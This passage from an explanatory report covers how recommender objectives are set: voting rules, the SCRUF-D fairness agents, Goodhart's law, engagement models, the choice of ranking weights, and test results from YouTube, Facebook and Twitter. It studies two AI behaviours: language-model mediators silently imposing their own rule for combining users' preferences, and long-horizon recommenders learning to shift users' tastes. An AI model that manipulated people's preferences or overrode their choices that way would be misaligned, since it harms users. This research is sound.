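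The formulas also require different comparisons between people. Doubling the third group's numbers, as if its members had used a longer scale, changes the sums to 20 and 22, so the second policy now has the higher sum as well as the higher minimum and product. Adding ten to each of the third group's numbers instead leaves the first policy with the higher sum, but also gives it the higher minimum (9 to 6) and product (891 to 540). Pennock and colleagues report that economists generally doubt whether the absolute size of one person's utility can be compared with another's. A platform that computes any of these scores assumes some kind of comparison between people, even if nobody has stated it.

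### Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency seems to avoid comparing people. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. A policy that gave the three groups (5, 6, 5) would fail this test. Everyone could agree to replace it with the second policy, which gives group 1 more and leaves the others no worse off.

The first policy is better for groups 1 and 2 and the second is better for group 3, so both are efficient and the principle cannot rank them. A policy that gave one group everything could also be efficient, if helping the others would make that group worse off. Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of engineering that deals with several goals at once, can identify the efficient policies, known as the Pareto frontier, but somebody must still choose among them.

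Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017) note in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* that recommender research typically uses such methods to limit the loss on one measure, usually accuracy, while improving another, such as diversity. A team that accepts a 1% loss of accuracy ends up at a different point from a team that accepts 5%, and there is no mathematical way to decide which team is right. Looking for the frontier is still worthwhile because some measures that seem to conflict can be improved together. Burke and Abdollahpouri cite work at LinkedIn that combined the perspectives of recruiters and users in one objective and produced more fruitful interactions.

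A weighted sum, the usual form of a value function, can also miss efficient policies. Suppose three policies, all efficient, give two groups (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the weights sum to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4, while at least one of the lopsided policies scores 5 or more. No choice of weights therefore selects the compromise, but maximizing either the minimum or the product of the two groups' payoffs does.

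### Fairness concerns as voters

*Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* describes SCRUF-D, which uses voting inside a recommender. Aird, Farastu and colleagues developed it with Kiva in mind, a non-profit whose website lets people fund small loans, mostly in the developing world. Kiva's mission includes "global financial inclusion", but lenders may have biases about who deserves support. The designers assume that fairness has several meanings within one system. A news service, for example, might need to balance urban and rural stories fairly over a month but offer a range of political views every day. A single formula would handle these requirements badly, so SCRUF-D gives each concern its own agent, a piece of software that measures how well recent recommendations have served that concern and can propose reordering the recommendations.

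When a lender arrives, the system goes through these steps:

1. An ordinary recommender produces a personalised list of loans.
2. Each agent computes a fairness score between 0 and 1 from the lists that recent users received. It also has a compatibility score, which estimates how interested this lender is likely to be in the loans it promotes.
3. An allocation rule decides which agents take part for this lender.
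4. The chosen agents and the recommender each submit a ranking or a set of scores, and a voting rule combines them into the final list.
5. The system adds that list to the history, which changes the fairness scores for the next arrival.

The allocation can work in several ways. "Least Fair" always picks the agent with the lowest fairness score. "Lottery" draws one agent at random, with chances proportional to its unfairness multiplied by the square of its compatibility. "Weighted" includes every agent and weights each agent's vote by that same product.

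The lottery favours agents whose targets are further from being met and that are more compatible with the new lender. Suppose one agent's target is for 20% of recommended loans to come from countries that lenders neglect, and the actual share over the last 100 lenders was 12%. Its fairness score is 12/20 = 0.6, so its unfairness is 0.4. A second agent, which promotes loans of a neglected size, has an unfairness of 0.1. The new lender's compatibility is 0.5 with the first agent and 0.8 with the second. Multiplying each agent's unfairness by the square of its compatibility gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.100 and 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, so the country agent has a 61% chance of taking part.

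In *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, Aird, All and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of allocation and voting rules on real and synthetic data. The real data covered 110,371 lending actions by 4,005 Kiva lenders. For these, they set targets of 30% for loans of the protected size, which made up about 4% of the total, and 20% for loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. The synthetic data had 500 users and 5,000 items, with a target of 25% for each of two agents. They compared Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and a simpler method called Rescoring, which adds a fixed bonus to the score of every protected item.

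The rules balanced accuracy and fairness differently. Copeland generally gave the fairest but least accurate lists, Rescoring leaned towards accuracy, and Borda fell in between. Ranked Pairs was close to Copeland on the Kiva data, but on the synthetic data it was less accurate and less fair than Rescoring with weighted allocation.

Tie-breaking is part of the explanation. The agents rank items only by whether they are protected, so their ballots contain many ties. Copeland counts a tie as half a win, while this version of Ranked Pairs breaks ties at random, often in ways that let the recommender's order prevail. Weighted allocation also caused a problem for both rules because it split the agents' influence, so their ballots seldom reinforced one another and the recommender outvoted them.

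In a further experiment, synthetic users arrived in three waves. The first two were each receptive to one agent, and the last was receptive to neither. Least Fair kept choosing the agent that was furthest behind, even when the current users had little interest in its items, and passing over the other. Combined with Ranked Pairs, Least Fair produced fairer results than weighted allocation but substantially reduced accuracy.

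Both agents in these experiments used the same definition of fairness. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined agents with different definitions, using film ratings as well as Kiva's loans, and showed that the architecture can run them together. They acknowledged that they had set the fairness measures without fully consulting stakeholders.

The experiments give good evidence that the choice of rule matters and that software can handle several fairness concerns at once. They give weaker evidence about what would happen on Kiva's website, because they replay old data and can't show how lenders would respond to different lists. The recommender's vote also has its own weight, which the engineers set before any voting starts. This is one of the most consequential decisions in the system, because it determines how much the lender's taste counts against fairness to borrowers. Aird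 and colleagues point out that if the weight is too high, the agents may have no influence at all, and if it is too low, accuracy may suffer unacceptably.

### Letting language models mediate

A newer idea is to have agents representing the stakeholders argue in ordinary language, with a language model as mediator. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, who found that mediation could favour marginalised groups while numerical aggregation tended to raise total utility. That fits the theory, since a rule that adds ratings gives little weight to a small group. But the comparison covered only one aggregation rule, and a rule based on the minimum rating would presumably have treated small groups differently. The stakeholders were also archetypes with preferences drawn from written personas, so the result is about how a model treats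 imagined groups.

Mediation also has faults that a formula lacks. Forster and colleagues list bias towards the agent that speaks first, dominance by more articulate agents, and a tendency to conform. They would use voting rules to combine the agents' lists, because anyone can trace how a given ballot affected the result. They would also explore mediation as a supplement, since it might preserve meanings that are lost in the numbers.

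A mediator must also use some standard of fairness, and might not reveal which one. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models the ratings of two people who had to agree on one of five options. In one case, the first person gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, while the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C has the higher total, 10 to 8, but D has the higher minimum, 4 to 1. Du used 1,200 such conflicts, half made up and half built from real film ratings, and varied what the users said about who should choose the rule for combining their ratings.

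When users didn't say how to combine their preferences, the models named a single option in at least 93% of cases, rather than leaving the choice of method to the users. On the made-up ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the higher sum 95.5% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 43.9%. On the film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure dropped to 55.6%. Running an identical prompt again changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use, so an inability to calculate doesn't explain these results.

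The remedy was for users to say that they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences. The models then almost always set out what each method would choose and asked which one the users preferred. Two people picking a restaurant can answer that question, but a feed with millions of users would need some other body to answer it. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) had already found that different models resemble different rules. Gemma 3 came closest to "most pleasure", which ranks an item by the rating of whoever likes it most and ignores everyone else.

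### Finding out what people prefer

All of these rules assume that someone has already collected people's preferences, which is often the weakest step for recommenders. Few people have a ranking of value functions in mind. Platforms predict survey answers poorly for any single post, and choosing a Borda count over a Copeland vote can't fix that. The utilities of 9 and 1 in the example above are invented, and a real platform would have to get them from clicks, surveys or a designer's guess.

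Software agents don't remove this difficulty, because a fairness agent has whatever preferences its programmer gave it. Forster and colleagues criticise systems built from language-model agents for treating a stakeholder's values as a fixed policy that can be written down once, when little research has examined how to elicit, check and revise those values.

Honest, well-measured preferences may also be too far apart for a single result to represent anyone. In an example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, one of four friends rates travelling by private car at 7 out of 7 for safety and another rates it at 1, so an average of 4 describes neither view. Their method lets people form several groups, each with its own agreement, and anyone can refuse an agreement that is too far from their own position. Using data from a public consultation and a European survey of values, they report substantially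 higher individual utilities than with a single consensus. Some of that gain follows from the measure, because it scores people by how close the agreement is to their original view, and smaller groups can stay closer to their members' views. The approach suits a recommender that can give each group a different feed, but it can't help where one group's feed harms other people, as the heated feed did.

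People may also have reason to lie about their preferences. In the five-voter example, b wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If the three voters who prefer a falsely rank b last, a wins with 6 points to 5 for c and 4 for b. If the other two expect this and falsely rank c first to stop a, c wins with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for b, even though all five actually prefer b to c.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't cover how often these opportunities arise or whether voters would notice them. Software might detect them more readily than people do. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a benchmark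 for this that compares the ballots language models submit under plurality, Borda and approval voting with their assigned true preferences.

Aird and colleagues set the issue aside because one organisation builds all of SCRUF-D's agents and they aren't rivals. That is reasonable when Kiva's own engineers build the agents, but it wouldn't hold if borrowers' associations or record labels supplied their own. Such an agent could gain influence by raising its own target, without falsifying a ballot. In the lottery example, raising the country agent's target from 20% to 40% would cut its fairness score from 0.6 to 0.3 and give it more turns, even though what lenders saw hadn't changed.

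### Who votes, and on what

Aggregation rules require a list of voters. In SCRUF-D, the recommender represents the arriving lender, and whichever agents somebody decided to build represent borrowers, so a group with no agent has no vote. Forster and colleagues allow designers to split a stakeholder into several agents. In a Borda count with equal ballots, dividing "the public" into three would therefore triple its points. A system designer can settle such questions in a configuration file, whereas political systems spend a great deal of effort on similar questions of suffrage and apportionment.

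The outcome also depends on how the options were chosen. In their experiments, Aird and colleagues let agents rank only the items that the recommender had already returned, so a loan it had left out could not win, however strongly an agent would have supported it. The same limit applies to larger decisions. Stakeholders who vote on how much weight a feed should give to comments have no say in whether it should carry advertising.

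Some interests should perhaps never be overridden by a vote. Suppose that each of the three groups would have a utility of 4 without an agreement. Under majority rule, groups 1 and 2 can pass the first policy, which gives them 9 each and leaves group 3 with 1. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) uses the term harmful exclusion for a plan that leaves some group worse off than no agreement would, and compares majority rule with unanimity in experiments with language-model representatives. If everyone votes for their own interest, unanimity blocks the first policy but permits the second, which gives all three groups more than 4. However, unanimity also lets any one group hold out for better terms, and it protects the existing arrangement even if that arrangement is unjust.

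Designers can protect particular groups by building limits into the aggregation procedure. Cissé and Mouhoub (2026), in *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*, observe that neither Borda nor majority comparisons have a safeguard against a majority's tastes dominating the result. On a database of academic authors, the Borda methods recommended no women. Their alternative merges users with similar ratings before aggregating, and rejects any merger that would worsen the balance between men and women, the variety of the list or the representation of minorities by more than a set tolerance. For lists of 20 films, it improved on Borda and majority comparison in all three respects. On data from a dating site, neither their method nor the classical rules narrowed the gap in satisfaction between men and women. Cissé and Mouhoub connect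 this failure with earlier findings that equal outcomes are not always the right target when groups want different things.

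## Why a system can meet its target and miss the goal

Suppose the stakeholders agree that a feed should show people posts they will be glad to have seen. The system can't record whether people are glad, so the engineers choose something they can count, such as comments or minutes of use, and build the system to increase it. That count can rise for years while people get less of what the stakeholders agreed on, even if everyone is honest and the code works.

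### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several causes that the popular version does not distinguish.

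A proxy may have been only loosely correlated with the goal from the start. Picking the highest scores then selects for error as well as quality. At the typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real survey answers, a post whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will have a real answer only 0.4 standard deviations above average, on average, if both follow a bell curve. This is still better than choosing at random, but the result always falls short of the prediction. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

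Optimisation can also push a proxy into a range where nobody has checked that it still tracks the goal. Among ordinary headlines, more clicks may well mean more interest. But a system that searches millions of headlines for the most clickable will find the ones that omit the one fact the reader wants, which would have been hard to predict from data on ordinary headlines.

The harm from pushing a proxy to extremes depends on how its errors are distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and examine what happens to the goal as the proxy gets very large. If both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the goal rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points for each extra point of proxy, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, that is 0.8.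 They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, even though the correlation between proxy and goal approaches zero among the top scorers.

Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the error does. Without that assumption, the formula can give a negative result. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it gives −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of proxy. This would happen in a feed if whatever inflates clicks also made posts worse, and varied more from post to post than quality did.

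Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, are more dangerous because the top scores then consist mostly of error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors coincide with low value, and pushing up the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that proxy and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error's tail is thicker than the goal's. Only data can show which of these cases describes a real feed, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

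A company's own actions can also weaken the link between proxy and goal. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of Twitter making videos play automatically. After that change, a "watched" video presumably revealed less about what the viewer wanted.

Finally, people adapt to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Creators who learn that comments count toward a post's ranking can end every post with a question. Better statistics would help with noisy predictions but wouldn't stop creators from doing this.

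### More engagement, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement, which companies often defend as evidence of what users want, can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

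Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user goes through items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants more.
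- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user keeps scrolling for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W and brings nothing. So the expected session length T and benefit S are:

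T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and T is zero. Otherwise the two formulas combine into S = v/(1 − q) − W × T, the value of the items the user wanted minus the worth of all the time spent. A change that lengthens sessions therefore makes the user worse off if the value it adds per extra item is less than W. The company can't see this loss directly, because it can observe T but not S.

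These examples set W at 1:

| Feed | v | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

Every change from the starting point lengthens the session, but only one helps the user. If the company keeps raising p, sessions reach 15 items at p = 10/11, where the benefit is zero. Slightly beyond that, the user quits. Someone watching session lengths would see them rise steadily and then suddenly collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". The company wouldn't get any warning from return visits either, because in this model a user comes back as reliably for a benefit of 1 as for a benefit of 10.

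Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available feed, then it is either more moreish or padded, meaning that it holds the user's interest for longer with items of lower value. Their example of padding is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

Gripping items may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose an item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 3 + p, while q stays at 0.8. The benefit then rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero near p = 0.94. Maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no item is very moreish and all have similar value. If p never exceeds 0.1, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and sessions on the best feed average five items, their theorem limits the user's loss to about 1.3 points out of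 roughly 10.

So a company needs to know what kind of content it has, and it can't learn this from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A company could also ask how long people had meant to stay. Eliminating unwanted time would be a poor goal, though, because a company would also meet it if nobody opened the app.

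The kind of content also determines whether a design change helps. Suppose one slot in ten holds a reminder to take a break, which has no value and neither hooks users nor satisfies their curiosity. In the very moreish feed, the average session drops from 14 items to about 10, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 5. In the starting feed, the same reminder lowers the benefit from 10 to 9.4.

The model is theoretical, so it can show that engagement may mislead but not how often this happens. It assumes that users correctly estimate whether a visit will be worth it, and that the feed doesn't change their tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make a moral decision to side with the reflective self.

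A different response is to let the system recommend nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes this for outings, where someone may spend time and fuel crossing town to a disappointing restaurant. The system makes a suggestion only if the chance that the visit is worth the trip passes a threshold. Otherwise, it makes none or offers something safer. Uğurel and Yabe tested it on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what a real person would have enjoyed without the suggestion.

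### Inferring what an action is worth

A company that has to set weights still needs to know how much a click or a reply reveals about whether the user valued an item. Milli and colleagues estimated this for Twitter's algorithmic notifications, starting from a rare action whose meaning seemed clear, which they call an anchor. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that anyone who pressed it had not valued that notification.

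A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose users clicked on 2,000 of 10,000 notifications and valued 5,000. The researchers estimated how often people click on notifications they don't value by using ones that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed nobody valued. If people clicked on 14% of those, they would also have clicked on about 14% of the 5,000 unvalued notifications, or 700. The other 1,300 clicks were on valued notifications, so the probability that a user valued a notification they clicked on is 65%.

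Now suppose users pressed "See less often" on 140 of the notifications they had clicked. All 140 must be among the 700 unvalued ones, so 20% of unvalued clicks lead to a press. If users clicked and replied to 100 notifications and pressed the button on 2 of them, then at the same 20% rate about 10 of the 100 were unvalued. A notification that gets a reply therefore has about a 90% chance of being valued.

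The calculation has to take clicks into account because people often open a notification before deciding that they dislike it. Milli and colleagues found this out when a version of their model without that link made most actions look like signs of dislike. These are some of the probabilities they estimated from three days of data covering millions of users:

| Action | Probability of value, ignoring the link | Probability of value, full model |
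|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourited | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The method can also evaluate combinations of actions, which a weighted sum cannot. When someone opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability was 0.91. It was only 0.64 if the person was already in the app, where other things could explain the time spent.

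The method depends on three formal assumptions. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user did, pressing it must not cause any of the other actions, and once someone has pressed it, the actions that led up to the press must give no further information about value. The assumption about random notifications is the hardest to believe, since some users must have valued some of them. Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic, and warn that if the old algorithm was tuned for clicks, people may click more on its choices for reasons other than value.

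The unadjusted results also include a probability of −0.07 that a user valued a notification before opting out of notifications altogether. Probabilities can't be negative, so the assumptions don't hold exactly. The researchers set the figure to zero.

The choice of anchor also defines what "value" means. Replies score 0.93 because people rarely ask to see less of what they have just replied to, but someone enjoying a furious argument wouldn't ask to see less of it either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self may be the one making that choice. Milli and colleagues rejected favourites as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They checked whether their estimates looked sensible, and recommend further checks, such as comparing the estimates with surveys and seeing whether more users complain or leave once a feed uses them.

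### Choosing weights

If one action is better evidence of value than another, it seems to deserve a larger weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, show that this can be wrong. In their model two creators, whom they call producers, compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has made the better item. The system predicts several kinds of behaviour, and each kind has three properties:

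- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to respond in that way to the better item than to the worse one.
- Noise is the variance of the system's predictions of that behaviour.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for producers to provoke the behaviour artificially.

The weight that serves the user best is proportional to a prediction's value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose a predicted survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16, while a predicted like has a faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The ratios are 2.5 and 10, so the like should have four times the weight of the survey answer, even though the survey answer is four times as faithful. A company that wants to rely more on surveys would do better to improve its predictions of the answers before raising their weight.

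In the model, strategy-robustness does not affect which weights are best for users. The two producers find it equally hard to game the ranking, so they put the same effort into it. Their efforts cancel out, and the better item is as likely to come first as it would be without gaming. The producers have wasted that effort, however, so the best weights for them discourage gaming by favouring behaviours that are faithful and hard to fake.

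Noise affects producers less predictably. They waste the most effort on gaming the ranking at some intermediate level of noise. When predictions are very noisy, the ranking is close to random and gaming it is pointless. When they are very precise, a little effort can't change the order.

The result that users needn't care about gaming depends on the assumption that producers' effort changes only the predictions. But a misleading headline also wastes the reader's time, and one producer may be much better at writing such headlines than another. Milli and colleagues note that the result would fail if effort improved the content, and it would presumably also fail if effort made it worse.

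They tested the formula for users on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, with counts of the six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry). As an illustration, they counted a "love" as one unit of value and every other reaction according to its correlation with love. For each month of 2017, they ranked the links with at least 100,000 views using three sets of weights. One came from their formula, one used faithfulness alone, and one was Facebook's own, which leaked documents show gave each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. They calculated the first two sets from the previous month's data.

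The formula produced more user value than either alternative. It also beat faithfulness alone, which would have been the best choice without noise. Its top links contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checking partners, and came from higher-quality sites.

The finding about misinformation is more persuasive because the formula wasn't designed to target it. The finding about value mainly shows that accounting for noise helps predict a measure the researchers themselves built from love reactions. The test also reordered old links for an average user, so it can't show how people would have responded to the new ranking, or what publishers would have done once they noticed that love reactions moved links up.

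### How creators respond

A ranking changes what people post as well as which posts they see, because creators and publishers notice what it rewards. Suppose a platform gives comments more weight, and every creator starts ending posts with "Agree or disagree?" If comments double everywhere, the order of the posts stays the same, but each comment is now weaker evidence of interest, and everyone's feed is full of questions.

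The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that research has neglected how feeds affect what people post. Most studies test whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs, and their results vary. Clementson describes ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages. People who post learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to read. A feed could therefore have little short-term effect on readers' opinions and still seriously damage the supply of information. Kevin Munger, on the blog *Never Met a Science*, goes further and argues that feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

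An experiment that changes the ranking for a few thousand users can't detect how the change would affect what creators make. Nearly all of the creators' audience still has the old ranking, so they have no reason to write differently, and both groups in the experiment choose from the same supply of posts. A company could run tests on creators instead, but Milli and colleagues point out that these tend to interfere with the tests already running on users. They suggest watching indirect signs, such as whether new ranking weights favour low-quality sites, since that would probably encourage people to make more low-quality material.

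### Slow effects and long horizons

Creators take months to change their habits, and readers may take as long to lose trust in a feed. A value function that contains only the predicted response to the next item leaves out these slow effects. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (May 2026) describes a Pinterest system that adjusts ranking weights for each request according to the immediate result. The paper states that the system doesn't explicitly capture retention or other later effects.

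Short-term learning can also preserve its own mistakes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment involving content about celebrities, explains that when a system underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it seldom shows them content about it. The person then has few chances to respond, so the system collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Showing more of the subject for a while can interrupt this cycle, but the effect lasts only if the system learns from the responses.

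Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions for their total reward over time, so it can take later effects into account. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes recommendation in these terms. The state is the user and their history, the action is the item shown, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the item's effect on the user's state.

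Suppose a sensational feed earns 3 clicks a day and leaves an 80% chance that the user returns the next day, while a solid feed earns 2 clicks and leaves a 95% chance. A system that maximizes today's clicks chooses the sensational feed. Over the user's whole stay, that feed earns 3/(1 − 0.80) = 15 clicks and the solid one earns 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, so a system that maximizes long-term clicks would choose the solid one. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument for fairness, that giving a disadvantaged group more exposure may reduce engagement now but keep the group from leaving later.

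The user's tastes are part of the state, so changing them can also raise the total. Suppose a system gives up one click a day for ten days to make someone fonder of a subject that easily wins their clicks, and then gains one click a day for the next ninety. It ends up 80 clicks ahead. A system with a long horizon might learn to do this without any engineer intending it, but one that optimises only for the next click never would. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this as a direct incentive to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

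Optimising for the long term doesn't fix a bad proxy either. *PrefRec* (2022) trains a recommender on comparisons between users' histories to increase long-term engagement, and reports better results on that measure than earlier methods. But the user of the very moreish feed also keeps coming back, while getting a benefit of 1. The reward would also leave out effects on people who don't use the feed, unless someone added them.

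Avoiding reinforcement learning reduces the risk that a system will shift users' tastes, but doesn't eliminate it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that companies repeatedly retrain their systems, adjust the settings and keep the versions that do best for the business. That process could favour a version that shifts tastes, even if each model predicts only the next click. The paper also notes that platforms became interested in long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, so short-term prediction has drawbacks too.

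Carroll and colleagues propose using past data to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalising changes outside a range of "safe shifts". One way to define that range is by how people's preferences would have developed without the system's interference. Their model predicted well how simulated users would respond to new recommenders, but researchers can look up a simulated user's preferences directly, which they can't do with real people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences compared with a reference policy.

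Both proposals require someone to choose the comparison, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. The choice is especially hard for someone who has used ranked feeds since childhood, because there is no record of what they would have liked without those feeds. People may also disagree about whether a given change was harmful. For example, a listener who comes to love jazz through a music app may be grateful that the app changed their preferences.

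## What company records show about how objectives are set

Companies have run some of the experiments needed to test these theories. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each kept groups of users on an altered ranking for months or years. Some of what they learned is now public through company announcements, leaked documents, published code and the recollections of people who built the systems.

All of these sources are selective. Companies announce the changes they are proud of, and employees who leak documents choose the ones that trouble them. Facebook's internal debates are the best documented because of its leaks, but they weren't necessarily the worst. The records are good evidence of what a company changed and measured, but weaker evidence of its reasons. A memo shows what its author argued, but the manager who approved the change may have had other reasons.

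### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time to surveys

Until 2012 YouTube's recommender maximised clicks. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click and holds viewers for one minute, while another has a 5% chance and holds them for six minutes. The first ranks higher on clicks, but the second ranks higher on expected watch time, at 0.3 minutes compared with 0.1.

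Clicks fell after YouTube switched to watch time, but retention rose in the long run, according to a 2021 account by the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Watch time was also a company-wide goal. In John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, Goodrow describes a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which YouTube set in 2012 and reached in 2016. The ranking formula therefore followed from an objective that the company's leaders chose.

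The rise in retention is YouTube's own finding, and much else about online video changed in those years. However, it agrees with what other platforms report. Participants at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally found that long, effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or following a creator, predict retention better than quick ones. But neither retention nor watch time distinguishes a video that people were glad to watch from one that only held their attention, which is the problem Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes.

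YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers what they thought of a video, and a model that predicts how viewers who weren't surveyed would answer. One version offered the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are positive because people seldom choose the lower options on an ordinary scale. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues at Google describe a neural network that predicts these "satisfaction objectives" for use in ranking.

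YouTube uses viewers' stated preferences, but the public accounts leave out how much weight it gives them. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much watch time YouTube would give up to make a viewer more satisfied.

### Tests whose results changed with time

Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and rose above that of a holdout group.

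Facebook ran a similar test in the other direction, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down material such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The first result comes from a leaked 2019 document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, so the two may measure activity slightly differently.

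In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would have made prioritising quality look harmful. Someone had to be willing to continue the experiment despite poor early results for long enough to see them improve. The delay fits Jannach's story of readers who slowly lose trust in a news site, though it could also arise if the most irritated users stopped coming while the rest behaved as before.

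Two cases can't establish that favouring quality usually benefits a platform. Business books are also more likely to describe a demotion after which watch time recovered than one that reduced it permanently. Most platforms at the workshop do give quality substantial weight, and participants generally believed that many quality measures raise retention. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies also have other reasons to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators, the press and ethics. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether a company demotes clickbait to protect its revenue, its reputation or its users.

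Tests of chronological feeds show why companies rank posts by predicted engagement. In 2016 Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological timeline. A 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Several platforms at the workshop reported that similar long-running tests reduced time spent and retention for months or years.

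These losses are large, but they measure only use, and a person who sees 38% fewer posts may be better or worse off. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking for engagement, because the ordinary feed uses quality terms and many other factors besides predicted clicks, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some filters. In Twitter's test, the rate of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher in the chronological group, so turning off the ranking also removed some protection. Like other tests that changed only what viewers saw, these didn't measure how creators would respond.

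### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

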